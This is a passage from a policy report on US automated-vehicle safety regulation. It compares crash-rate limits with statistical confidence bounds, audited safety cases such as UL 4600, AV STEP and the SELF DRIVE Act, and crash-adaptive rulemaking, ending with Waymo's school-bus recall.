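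The result depends on how automated vehicles improve. As a rough calculation, suppose they drove a tenth of the 3 trillion miles that Americans cover each year. At the 2015 death rate of 1.12 per 100 million miles, crashes with human drivers over the same distance would kill about 3,360 people a year. Vehicles 10 per cent safer would save 336 lives a year, and vehicles 90 per cent safer would save 3,024. Banning the 10 per cent safer vehicles for five years would therefore lead to 1,680 more deaths, but if the ban brought forward the 90 per cent safer vehicles by even a year, it would save more lives than that. RAND argues that a ban would instead delay the safer vehicles, because developers improve their systems by putting them on the road.

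The choice looks less stark now. When RAND published its study, no company ran a driverless taxi service open to the public. Waymo now reports 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026). A strict limit applied to each company separately would let Waymo keep operating while slower rivals caught up. But while those rivals waited, crashes they could have prevented would still happen in places that Waymo doesn't serve.

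### Letting a fleet grow with its record

A developer needs a fleet before it can produce a convincing crash record. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that there was no practical and proven way to establish an automated vehicle's safety before widespread use, because deaths and injuries are so rare per mile. She recommended a framework in which use would grow gradually as the vehicles met stricter safety criteria. Each stage would produce the evidence for allowing a larger fleet, and few people would be exposed to the system while its safety was least certain.

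Congress has considered something similar for exempt vehicles, but with increases set by date. RAND researchers described proposals to raise the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, either directly to 100,000 or to 25,000 at first and more in later years. Under Kalra's approach, a company would have to earn each increase.

Families for Safe Streets, an advocacy group founded by people whose loved ones were killed or seriously injured in crashes, has published the most specific version of this limit. Its *Safety First, Always*, released in June 2026, proposes that an ADS show at least a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes before full commercial deployment. Supervised pilots could start earlier, at example thresholds of twice and then four times as safe as human drivers.

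San Francisco favours the same general direction. Its county transportation authority has adopted a report on a "safety-focused" permitting framework, and SFCTA (2026) describes staff efforts to win state and federal support for performance-based permitting, in which a company's permission to operate depends on measured results. The city supports automated driving if deployment is incremental. It also has reason to measure more than crashes, because a crash rate does not count a stalled car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. Waymo cars stalled in the road on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across the city.

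Staging still leaves the public exposed to a system that nobody has shown to be safe. In an April 2018 article in Time, Geistfeld objected that Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle had killed in Arizona, had never agreed to take part in the experiment. To protect people in her position without stopping development, he pointed to the 1986 federal vaccine law, which uses a tax on vaccines to pay fixed compensation to people who give up the right to sue.

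### The rule as a formula

Suppose a fleet has $k$ crashes of a chosen type in $m$ miles. Its observed rate is $k/m$, but luck affects $k$, so the rule should use an upper confidence bound, a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. If $\lambda_H$ is the human benchmark and $c$ the fraction of it that the law allows, the fleet complies when

$$U_{1-\alpha}(k,m) \le c\,\lambda_H, \qquad U_{1-\alpha}(k,m) = \frac{\chi^2_{1-\alpha,\;2k+2}}{2m}$$

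The second expression is the standard upper bound for independent random events. In it, $\chi^2_{1-\alpha,\;2k+2}$ is a value from the chi-squared distribution, which any statistics package can calculate, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level.

Take a benchmark of 3 injury crashes per million miles, $c$ = 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence. The limit is then 1.5 per million miles. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

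| Crashes | Miles (millions) | Observed rate per million miles | Upper bound per million miles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | Fails |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.05 | Passes |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.70 | Fails |
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.45 | Passes |

The last two fleets have the same observed rate, but only the one with more miles passes. The fleet with no crashes fails because its million miles are too few to rule out a bad system.

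### What a drafter must decide

The first choice is which type of crash to count. Deaths matter most but are too rare for most fleets to measure, while counting every crash would give a scraped bumper the same weight as a broken leg. Injury crashes are a reasonable compromise. The choice of crash type can decide which companies pass. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the Families for Safe Streets framework, argues that Waymo has already reached the tenfold standard. Waymo's reported 94 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes does exceed tenfold. But it reports only 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, which makes it about 5.6 times as safe as the benchmark by that measure, and the proposed rule covers injuries as well as deaths.

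A crash-rate limit also needs a definition of exposure, the miles that count toward the rate. Miles with a safety driver aboard should not count, because that person may have prevented a crash. In a privately owned car that switches between human and automated driving, only the automated miles should count. A crash just after the system hands control to the driver should still count against the system, because otherwise it could improve its record by handing over control just before a crash.

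The drafter must then decide whether to set a separate limit for each ODD or pool the data from all of them. Separate limits show where a system drives badly, but they divide the evidence into small samples. Pooling gives a more precise crash rate but can hide poor performance in one ODD behind good performance in another.

Statistics can't determine the value of $c$. Setting it at 1 would only require an ADS to be no worse than human drivers. Geistfeld's factor of two corresponds to 0.5 and the Families for Safe Streets standard to 0.1. The group argues in Streetsblog San Francisco's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that beating human drivers is not enough, while RAND's modelling supports a value near 0.9 for early deployment. Changing Lanes suggests that regulators have chosen the right limit when some systems meet it and others can't. That is a good check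 that a limit is achievable, but it ties the law to the state of the industry and gives little guidance on how much risk the public should accept. All of these fractions also depend on which human drivers the benchmark describes.

A higher confidence level makes an unsafe fleet less likely to pass by luck, but it also makes a safe fleet more likely to fail. With 20 crashes in 20 million miles, the upper bound on the crash rate is 1.35 per million miles at 90 per cent confidence and 1.66 at 99 per cent, so the fleet would meet a limit of 1.5 at the lower level and fail at the higher. Even at 95 per cent, a fleet whose true rate was 1.0, a third below the limit, would fail about 44 per cent of the time over 20 million miles. A developer that wants to be sure of passing therefore needs a fleet much safer than the limit requires, or many more miles of driving.

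The time window involves a similar compromise. A year of driving may cover several software versions, while a month may cover only one but contain few crashes. If a company could start a new record with each version, it could remove a bad quarter's crashes from its record by releasing a minor update, so a rolling one-year window with fixed assessment dates seems safer.

One company can build a robotaxi, another can write its driving software and a third can run the service, so several businesses may share responsibility for it. A rule about driving would most naturally apply to the software developer, whose decisions affect every vehicle that uses the system, but US vehicle law requires the manufacturer to certify compliance. The rule would also have to combine the records of related companies. Otherwise, a developer could keep crashes in its worst city off its own record by moving its operations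 there into a subsidiary.

Finally, the drafter must decide what happens to a fleet that fails. An immediate nationwide ban would be hard to justify because a good fleet can fail by chance, and it would give companies a strong reason to hide crashes. A freeze on the fleet's growth is milder and fits the purpose of staging.

### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration. Its numbers are placeholders, and no legislature or agency has proposed it.

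Under the proposed rule, a developer may add vehicles to a fleet of 1,000 or more only while its record meets a crash-rate limit. On 31 March and 30 September each year, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the fleet's injury crashes per mile over the preceding 12 months must not exceed half the human benchmark for the same mix of roads, places and times of day. The developer must count every injury crash that occurs while the system is driving or within 30 seconds afterwards, whoever is at fault, and every mile the system drives on public roads without human supervision. If the 95 per cent lower confidence bound exceeds the human benchmark, the developer must suspend the fleet until the regulator accepts a remedy. Affiliated companies, and all versions of the same driving system, share one record.

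Under the clause, a developer must show that its fleet is at least twice as safe as the benchmark before expanding it beyond 1,000 vehicles, while the regulator must show that a fleet is worse than the benchmark before suspending it. A fleet with an uncertain record can keep operating at its present size.

### Easy miles and missing crashes

Companies choose where their vehicles drive, so they can improve their crash rates without improving their software. Suppose people have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and drive the same number of miles on each. Their overall rate is 2.5. An ADS that matched the human rate on each kind of road, but drove 95 per cent of its miles on freeways, would have an overall rate of 1.15. That is 46 per cent of the human rate, so with a large enough sample the ADS would appear twice as safe.

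Paragraph (2) of the clause addresses this by adjusting the benchmark to the fleet's own mix of driving. The benchmark for this fleet would fall to 1.15, and the apparent advantage would disappear. The adjustment is only as good as the human data behind it. If the benchmark doesn't distinguish a quiet avenue at 3 a.m. from the same avenue at rush hour, a company could lower its crash rate by sending empty cars out at night. A drafter could exclude miles without passengers or goods, but the rule would then also have to exclude crashes on those miles, even though an empty car can still hit someone.

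Companies may also leave crashes out of their reports. Safe Autonomy (2023) found 31 crashes that were reported to NHTSA but missing from the California motor vehicle department's database. Seven of them involved an actual or possible injury, including one in which a robotaxi run by Cruise collided with a fire truck and a passenger was seriously hurt. This shows that one database can miss serious crashes, though not necessarily because anyone concealed them, since the two agencies may require reports of different crashes.

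A legal limit would make companies more tempted to leave crashes out of their reports. In the 20-million-mile example, a fleet passes with 20 crashes and fails with 21, so a single missing report could determine whether it may grow. The regulator would therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the company. Insurance claims are promising because the injured person has a reason to file one, and Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have published a study of Waymo's liability claims. Police and hospital records could fill some of the remaining gaps. The penalty for hiding a crash should be much harsher than the penalty for failing the limit.

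Mileage should be checked as carefully as crash counts, because overstating it by a tenth lowers the crash rate about as much as hiding one crash in eleven. The AV Safety Data Act, a bill that a House subcommittee considered in January 2026, would require companies to publish their driverless miles, along with unplanned stops and cases of blocking emergency vehicles. Staff at the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) contributed to the bill and say that consistent data would help people compare operators with each other and with human drivers.

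### Companies with no record

A limit that only established fleets can meet may protect them from competition. This objection is serious because a new fleet would fail the test in the table even if its first million miles were perfect. Google's early fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, according to Kalra, but researchers still couldn't tell whether it would cause fewer injuries than human drivers.

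Staging addresses much of this. Under the model clause, a newcomer could run up to 1,000 vehicles without first proving anything about its crash rate, while the suspension rule would suspend a system with a very high crash rate fairly early. With a benchmark of 3 injury crashes per million miles, seven or more in the first million miles would trigger a suspension. People near a new fleet would still face more risk than those near an established one, which strengthens Geistfeld's case for compensating them.

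Other evidence could help to decide whether a newcomer should start. RAND has considered proxy measures for fleets with few miles. Kalra also discussed "shadow mode", in which the software makes driving decisions while a person drives, letting engineers compare the two without risk to the public. But shadow mode is expensive and favours companies that already sell cars, and in 2017 nobody had validated it as a test of safety. A newcomer could instead take the competency tests that NHTSA is developing, with the crash-rate limit replacing them as its fleet grew.

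### What an average can hide

A fleet can have a very low crash rate and still make the same dangerous mistake every week. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that an acceptable system must do more than lower overall risk. They would also limit the transfer of risk to vulnerable people and forbid driving that would count as negligent in a human. Suppose human drivers on a set of streets injure 100 people a year, 10 of them pedestrians, and a fleet replacing them injures 40, 20 of them pedestrians. Total injuries have fallen by 60 per cent, enough to meet a limit of half the human rate, but pedestrian injuries have doubled.

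Families for Safe Streets tries to prevent this with the second half of its proposal, the "Guard" rule, which requires an ADS to be no worse than human drivers in any single ODD. Changing Lanes supports the aim but points out that small ODDs produce too little data to distinguish a dangerous system from an unlucky one. A good system could lose its permission everywhere over one crash in a minor ODD, but the rule would protect nobody if regulators dismissed every such crash as chance. The review suggests that regulators agree on a common list of ODDs and a minimum sample for each, and judge performance in them by more frequent events, such as injuries and insurance claims.

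It also recommends counting unlawful driving that causes no crash. The Families for Safe Streets framework includes such a rule, with penalties that rise from review to suspension to loss of permission. Such a rule is probably the best reply to the objection, because it works where crash data are weakest. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus will usually hit no one, so the fault might not affect the crash rate for years. A camera on the bus would record it the first time.

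## The case for an audited safety argument

An audited safety argument would require the developer to explain in writing, before any of its robotaxis encounters a stopped school bus, why it expects the car to stop. Someone outside the company would then look for flaws in that reasoning.

A safety case can use test results and crash rates as evidence, but it also has to address what they leave out. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), the proposal known as AV STEP, conceded that available tests could not conclusively show whether an ADS is safe. The agency also wrote that the data, methods and metrics for a minimum standard did not yet exist, and its competency tests are still in development. Even good tests would sample only some situations, and crash rates can be measured only after crashes have happened. Neither covers how a company maintains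 its sensors, trains its remote staff or decides that a software update is ready. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices already rely on safety cases.

### A safety case for school buses

Suppose a robotaxi service runs on city streets at up to 35 miles per hour. The developer claims that its cars do not pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, wherever state law requires traffic to stop.

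The argument lists the ways in which that claim could turn out false. The car might recognize the bus too late, or misread its signals. It might apply the wrong law, since states differ on whether drivers on the far side of a divided road must stop. Or it might stop correctly and then move off too soon, perhaps because a remote employee told it to. The developer has to rule out each of these with evidence, and then check the whole claim against what happens on the road:

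| Part of the claim | Evidence | Does it come from real driving? |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes the bus at least 49 metres away | Fleet recordings; track tests with a half-hidden bus | The recordings do |
| It reads the lights and stop arm correctly | Recordings labelled by people, including low sun and rain | Yes |
| It applies the right state's law | Legal review; simulated streets with and without medians | No |
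| It waits until the signals end | Track tests; logs of remote instructions | The logs do |
| Cars in service pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped buses | Fleet logs; cameras on the buses | Yes |

At 35 miles per hour, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s², travels about 8 metres before braking and 41 while stopping, which gives the total of 49 metres. At 45 miles per hour, the total would be about 78 metres. Recordings that support the 49-metre figure may not support the 78-metre one, so the developer would need new evidence before raising the speed limit of its ODD.

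An assessor who only confirmed that every row had evidence beside it could miss a serious flaw. The company probably found its recorded encounters by searching the logs for school buses that its software had recognized. A bus that the software mistook for a delivery truck would never enter the sample, so the recognition rate would look perfect. A good assessor would get the school district's timetables or footage from the buses and check what the cars recorded at those places and times. That kind of suspicion is hard to write into a test procedure, which is the best reason to have a person examine the argument.

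Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, the best-known standard for safety cases of this kind, which the standards organization UL first published in 2020. The standard lists topics that a case must cover and common mistakes to avoid, and it calls for independent assessment, but it prescribes no road test or pass mark. NHTSA observed that industry standards for ADS generally don't define measurement methods or acceptable values. Two developers could therefore follow the same standard and promise quite different levels of safety around school buses.

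### What AV STEP would have added

AV STEP would have brought safety cases into federal oversight through a voluntary programme. Manufacturers, ADS developers, fleet operators and system integrators could have applied, even if their vehicles were already legal. NHTSA expected some to join to earn public trust, or because an insurer, local authority or business partner wanted federal review. Companies that needed an exemption would have had a stronger reason to apply.

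An applicant would have to explain how its vehicles obey traffic law, what they do when something fails and how they deal with passengers and other road users. An independent entity would assess the safety case and the company's conformity with industry standards. NHTSA would then review the application, ask for more information where necessary and set terms for taking part. The programme would have two steps. Step 1 would generally be for vehicles with a trained person supervising the system and ready to intervene, and Step 2 for vehicles without one.

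Admission would have shown that the company had followed well-documented engineering processes and had the people and resources to manage risks. NHTSA stated that admission would not be an assurance of safety, and the agency kept its usual powers to investigate and order recalls.

The continuing reports were probably the more valuable part of the programme. Participants would report periodically and after certain events, and NHTSA would publish much of what it received. In its comments on the proposal, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) objected to quarterly reports on hard braking, emergency stops and the ZIP codes where vehicles drove. It also objected to reporting traffic violations within five days whether or not police had issued a ticket, a requirement that would have covered a robotaxi that illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA hoped to learn from the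 reports which measurements to include in a future FMVSS, so the programme was partly a way to collect the data that a data-based standard needs.

When NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, it expected few companies to join and cited progress on its other ADS projects. Crowell & Moring report that commenters disagreed over how federal oversight should fit with state rules, and that some raised concerns about the independent assessor, which the agency had treated as essential.

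One of those projects keeps adjustable terms. For vehicles that need a general exemption from the safety standards, NHTSA now plans to issue an "operational authorization" alongside the exemption. The first authorization might allow a small, low-speed service in one district, and later ones could widen or change the terms as the system develops or problems appear. Robotaxis built on ordinary certified cars need no exemption, so this plan doesn't cover them.

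### The SELF DRIVE Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would require a safety case. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on 5 February 2026. Before selling an ADS, or a vehicle equipped with one, manufacturers would have to develop a case that its design, construction and performance pose no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. NHTSA would have to make this requirement an FMVSS by 30 September 2027.

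The case would describe the hardware and software, the ODD and the company's methods for analysing hazards. It would also give the acceptance criteria by which the company judged the system's performance, and explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. One is responding to emergency vehicles and school buses likely to be present in its ODD. Others concern pedestrians, traffic law and reaching a safe stop. (The bill cites the wrong paragraph for this list, which later drafting would presumably fix.)

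Each "ADS version" would need a completed safety case, but the bill doesn't define a version. If every software update counts, a developer that updates its cars every few weeks will mostly revise old cases, and an assessor would need to know which claims each revision affects. If only major releases count, a small update could make the school-bus claim false without anyone reviewing it again.

The bill would not require independent assessment of the safety case. Manufacturers would keep the case and give it to NHTSA on request. Lawyers at Sidley point out in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that this preserves self-certification. Yet once a manufacturer had developed a safety case for an ADS, states could no longer prohibit the sale of that ADS, even if nobody outside the company had read the case. States would keep their traffic, registration and insurance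 laws, and the lawyers think they might also keep some control over vehicles already in use, such as the power to revoke an operating licence.

The bill would improve the crash data in some ways. A national repository would replace the Standing General Order for ADS vehicles. Companies would report serious crashes and, every quarter, the miles driven with the ADS engaged. But the mileage requirement would lapse after five years, and NHTSA would then receive crash reports without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

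The SELF DRIVE Act has progressed slowly. Latta released the draft in January with Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship before a House subcommittee voted on 10 February, and she voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Opponents objected to the draft's limits on state authority and to what some members considered inadequate data. The subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 on party lines, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. The full committee approved a separate vehicle safety bill 48 to 1 on 21 May, but the SELF DRIVE Act is not among the 16 bills listed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026).

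A truck bill did better on 22 May, when the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a large highway bill with a section on automated trucks and buses. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that such a vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, report that committee leaders hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the final highway package. Despite the paper's title, only the committee had passed the bill. The two votes suggest that safety cases themselves have support in both parties.

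The package then stalled. In July, *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported that the highway bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the transportation bill, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act does not appear to have become law by early December, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January. Earlier versions, introduced in 2017 and 2021, failed.

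### Approval abroad

Other governments have gone further in making developers defend their safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations vehicle forum adopted its regulation on automated driving and a parallel global technical regulation, the form that self-certifying countries such as the United States can use. According to NHTSA's summary, the draft of the technical regulation covered the manufacturer's safety management system, its test methods, the submission of a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment. The manufacturer would therefore have to show both that its organization can manage safety and that a particular car drives well.

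The European Union's 2022 rules, which at first covered only small series of vehicles, combine documents, audits and tests. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety argument and its management system, and the manufacturer must report on safety after the vehicles enter service. The rules also include an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which shows that regulators can combine a numerical target with an audited safety argument. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the target equals one death per 300 million miles.

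Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister decides whether to authorize a vehicle, using safety principles based on "careful and competent" human drivers. A named company stays responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorization. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so there is no long record yet to judge it on.

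### Whether a judgement can be a standard

American carmakers doubt that an assessor's opinion could serve as a federal standard. In its comments on AV STEP, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked who would count as an acceptable assessor, what evidence would be enough and how outside assessment could fit with self-certification. It doubted that independent bodies could carry out the assessments. In its view, an FMVSS for ADS needs an objective standard that manufacturers can certify to, and manufacturers should be allowed to certify their own safety cases.

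The worry about objectivity is well founded. Competent assessors may disagree about whether 4,000 recordings of school buses include enough rainy mornings, whereas different laboratories can get the same result when they measure a stopping distance. A manufacturer would not know before the audit which assessor it would get. Sidley finds the same weakness in the SELF DRIVE Act, whose competencies depend on words such as "appropriately", "sufficient" and "likely". If NHTSA rejected a case because a car did not respond "appropriately" to a bus, the manufacturer could reasonably say that it read the word differently. Whether such a requirement can satisfy the Safety Act is a separate legal question.

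Regulators could make the assessment of safety cases depend less on opinion. The bill lets NHTSA set objective content requirements, such as a section on school buses, but a poor case could include every required section. Requiring numbers in the claims would help more. The assessor has to judge what counts as appropriate in "The car responds appropriately to school buses", whereas "the fleet passes fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped buses" is either true or false. Someone still has to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough. If NHTSA decides, that part of the safety case becomes an ordinary standard with a pass mark, and assessors use their judgement only for parts that nobody yet knows how to measure.

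Letting manufacturers certify their own cases would remove the assessor's discretion, but it would make another problem worse.

### A company arguing for its own product

The developer chooses the claims, the argument and the evidence, and it wants to conclude that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized safety cases in general for this bias in 2011. She warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that they would do better to look for ways in which it is dangerous.

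An outside reviewer doesn't always help. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the case full of errors. It put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for decades. People could easily make the same assumption about a robotaxi with many millions of safe miles.

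Defenders of safety cases can rightly reply that only the developer knows the system well enough to write the argument. The safeguards must therefore lie elsewhere. AV STEP called for disclosures about the reliability and credibility of the independent assessment, and would have made much of the application public. Britain's Act makes it a crime for a responsible company to withhold safety information or give false or misleading information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These measures deter dishonesty but do less to prevent sincere overconfidence, which seems to have been the larger problem with the Nimrod.

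### Indicators that can prove a claim wrong

Overconfidence is easier to correct if the safety case states in advance what would show that it is wrong. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim has failed, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

In the school-bus example, suppose the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a week. If its cars pass fewer than 1 in 10,000, as claimed, they should pass fewer than two on average over 20 weeks. Suppose they pass seven. Even if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, seven or more would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so the claim is almost certainly false. However, 20 weeks is a long time to leave children exposed to this risk while the evidence accumulates.

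The first row of the table can provide an earlier warning. Suppose the developer also claims that its cars first recognize a bus only when closer than 49 metres in no more than 1 case in 100. That allows about 10 late recognitions a week. If a software update raises the number to 25, the developer can see the problem within days, possibly before any car has passed a bus. Under suitable terms of operation, it would then have to keep its cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day until it had fixed the software and the safety argument.

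Attaching each measurement to a claim also addresses one of the carmakers' complaints about AV STEP. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that a count of hard stops means little without context, since another driver may have caused them. A late recognition is easier to interpret because the safety case already includes the reason 49 metres matters.

The company would still collect most of this data, so its monitoring could miss the same buses as its original evidence did. Cameras on the buses would provide an independent count of passes, and a regulator could require developers to reconcile their logs with that count. But indicators can test only the claims in the safety case. If the case doesn't cover a crossing guard waving traffic past a bus with a broken stop arm, a car could repeatedly mishandle that situation without crossing any threshold.

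## The case for reporting, recalls and rules revised after crashes

Nobody thinks to write rules for some situations, such as a crossing guard beside a broken stop arm, until a car mishandles them. People who want rules revised after crashes would therefore have regulators learn the hazards from fleets already on the road, investigate each failure, and require every company to fix any fault that regulators find.

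Automated cars suit this approach better than human drivers do. Their sensors record a crash in detail, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on witnesses. One piece of software drives the whole fleet, so a single correction can reach thousands of cars within days. Kevin Fodouop developed the fullest version of the idea from these two facts in a 2023 article, which he wrote as a law student at New York University. He called it "crash-adaptive regulation".

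### From one crash to a rule for everyone

Under Fodouop's plan, NHTSA would first require every developer to store the data needed to reconstruct a crash, in a form that shows what the system detected and why it acted as it did. A test vehicle can generate about 30 terabytes of data a day, so he suggests companies might hand over only the data from the last minute before impact. The agency would replay the crash in its own driving simulator or a contractor's and judge whether the system had kept the risk reasonable throughout. It would then rerun the crash with changes to see which would have prevented the collision.

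He gives the example of a car that fails to detect a pedestrian whose grey clothes match the road. Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour noticed such a pedestrian only 18 metres away, took half a second to respond and braked at 6 m/s². It needed 21.7 metres to stop, so it hit the pedestrian at about 15 miles per hour. The replays might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Change | Pedestrian noticed at (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Result |
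|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 21.7 | Collision at about 15 mph |
| Car notices earlier | 25 | 21.7 | Stops 3.3 m short |
| Car brakes at 9 m/s² | 18 | 16.7 | Stops 1.3 m short |
| Car drives at 25 mph | 18 | 16.0 | Stops 2.0 m short |

Any of these changes would have prevented the crash, so NHTSA would compare their drawbacks. Slower driving delays every trip, and harder braking makes rear-end crashes more likely. A system tuned to detect faint grey shapes earlier will sometimes brake for shadows. If the new setting prevented one pedestrian crash every 10 million miles and caused a needless hard stop every 1,000 miles, it would cause 10,000 needless stops for each crash it prevented. If one in 5,000 of those stops led to a rear-end collision, there would be two rear-end collisions for each pedestrian crash prevented. The change might still be worthwhile, since the pedestrian is more likely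 to be badly hurt. Fodouop would have NHTSA simulate such effects across all American traffic before choosing a standard, though simulation can't determine how much one kind of injury should count against another.

The new requirement would then apply to every developer. Fodouop's sample rule would require an ADS to detect pedestrians dressed like their surroundings from 100 feet (about 30 metres), and he adds that a real standard would vary the distance with speed. The distance would have to vary because the car in the example needs 22 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour but 44 metres from 45 miles per hour.

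A rule about detection would be hard to check from outside the car. Some systems learn to go straight from sensor data to driving decisions, without a separate step that labels something a pedestrian. Fodouop regards these systems as black boxes and urges NHTSA to act before the industry settles on them. The agency could also avoid the problem by turning the lesson of the crash into a track test with a dummy in a grey coat. NHTSA would then need to know only whether the car stopped, and each crash would add a case to the library of standard driving tests.

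Replays are also less certain than he assumes. He relies on an ADS behaving the same way every time, but modern systems don't, which is why the University of Michigan group ran each of its test cases three times. A simulator can also model braking accurately but render a grey coat at dusk badly, which is a serious weakness when the original mistake was in perception.

### Why not leave it to the courts

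Courts already respond to crashes after they happen, and Fodouop thinks this approach made sense while people did the driving. He uses a framework from the legal economist Steven Shavell, who compared liability with regulation partly on who has better information and which system costs less to run. The people in an ordinary crash know more about it than an agency could, and courts spend money only when somebody sues.

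Most of the evidence about an ADS crash is in the company's logs, and Fodouop expects companies to avoid storing data that could be used against them in court. Even with complete logs, a jury might have to decide whether a reasonable alternative design existed for software that engineers had trained to perform well on average, and whether that design would have prevented the particular crash. Making manufacturers liable regardless of fault would still require proof of what caused the crash, and Fodouop fears that it would delay a technology that saves lives.

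Part of Fodouop's argument is weaker than he intends, because if NHTSA made companies keep reconstruction data, injured people could demand it in court too, and the courts would lose much of their disadvantage. A better reason to prefer regulation is that a federal standard would extend the lesson of the grey coat to developers whose cars have never encountered one. A verdict binds only the parties to the case, and when Fodouop wrote, the few early lawsuits over automated driving had ended in settlements or a technical dismissal, or were still pending. He leaves open whether people should still be able to sue for compensation.

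### Sharing rare events and publishing rates

Owens wants developers to learn from one another before crashes happen. His shared library would hold near misses and unusual traffic scenes in a standard format that other developers could download and recreate in simulation or on a closed course. A company would submit the scene, such as a mattress falling off a truck, but keep its software's response secret. An outside body would check the quality of the data and remove company names, as already happens in PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers pool data on driver assistance. Owens also draws on aviation programmes. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, who might hesitate to report a mistake to the regulator that can suspend their licences.

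Newcomers would gain the most from the library, because a small fleet may go years without encountering a scene that a large one encounters every few weeks. The largest company would have the most scenes to contribute but would gain the least, because it has already encountered most of them. Owens would keep the library voluntary but have every developer certify each year whether it contributes. He also suggests charging users by the number of scenes they download. Free downloads for contributors would do little for the largest company, so NHTSA may need to offer it something else.

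A second proposal, from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, would give information to regulators and the public. In *Building Trust Through Transparency*, Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026) cite a survey in which only 13 per cent of American drivers said they would trust a ride in a self-driving car. They blame this partly on a lack of data that people can easily find and compare. Their proposed public dashboard, FIRST-AV, would extend an existing NHTSA website on ordinary crashes. Each quarter, it would show driverless vehicles' incidents per million miles by road type and driving conditions.

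A detailed database would be open only to regulators and approved researchers. Companies would report their driverless miles, hours and fleet size, along with monthly or quarterly totals of minor events such as hard braking and blocked intersections. If a company's totals rose above a set threshold, the company would temporarily face stricter reporting and might have to produce a plan to correct the problem.

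That threshold is the part most useful to a data-based standard, because it would let the regulator act on a pattern of bad driving before it caused a crash. Fung and colleagues don't give the threshold a value, and it would need to account for context, since another driver may be to blame for a hard stop.

The library and the database should stay separate. Companies are more frank when they report anonymously, but NHTSA can't order a recall of a fleet it can't identify. The agency would do better to require crash records that name the company and leave near misses to the voluntary library.

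### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recent recalls show how the existing system can correct problems found in a deployed fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after news coverage of a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses recorded more cases. Waymo said its corrective software had reached every affected car by 17 November, about a month after the investigation began, and it filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

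The robotaxi repair took a month, which is fast for a car repair, but the robotaxis kept passing buses afterward. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reports that most of the known cases came after the date of the fix.

That fact is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools were in session for about three months of the autumn before the fix and for eight or nine months between the fix and the query. Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it halved the rate. To measure the improvement, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. Still, nearly a year after the repair, the agency was only beginning to formally examine whether it had worked, and no other developer had a new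 federal duty to stop for school buses.

### Closed freeway lanes

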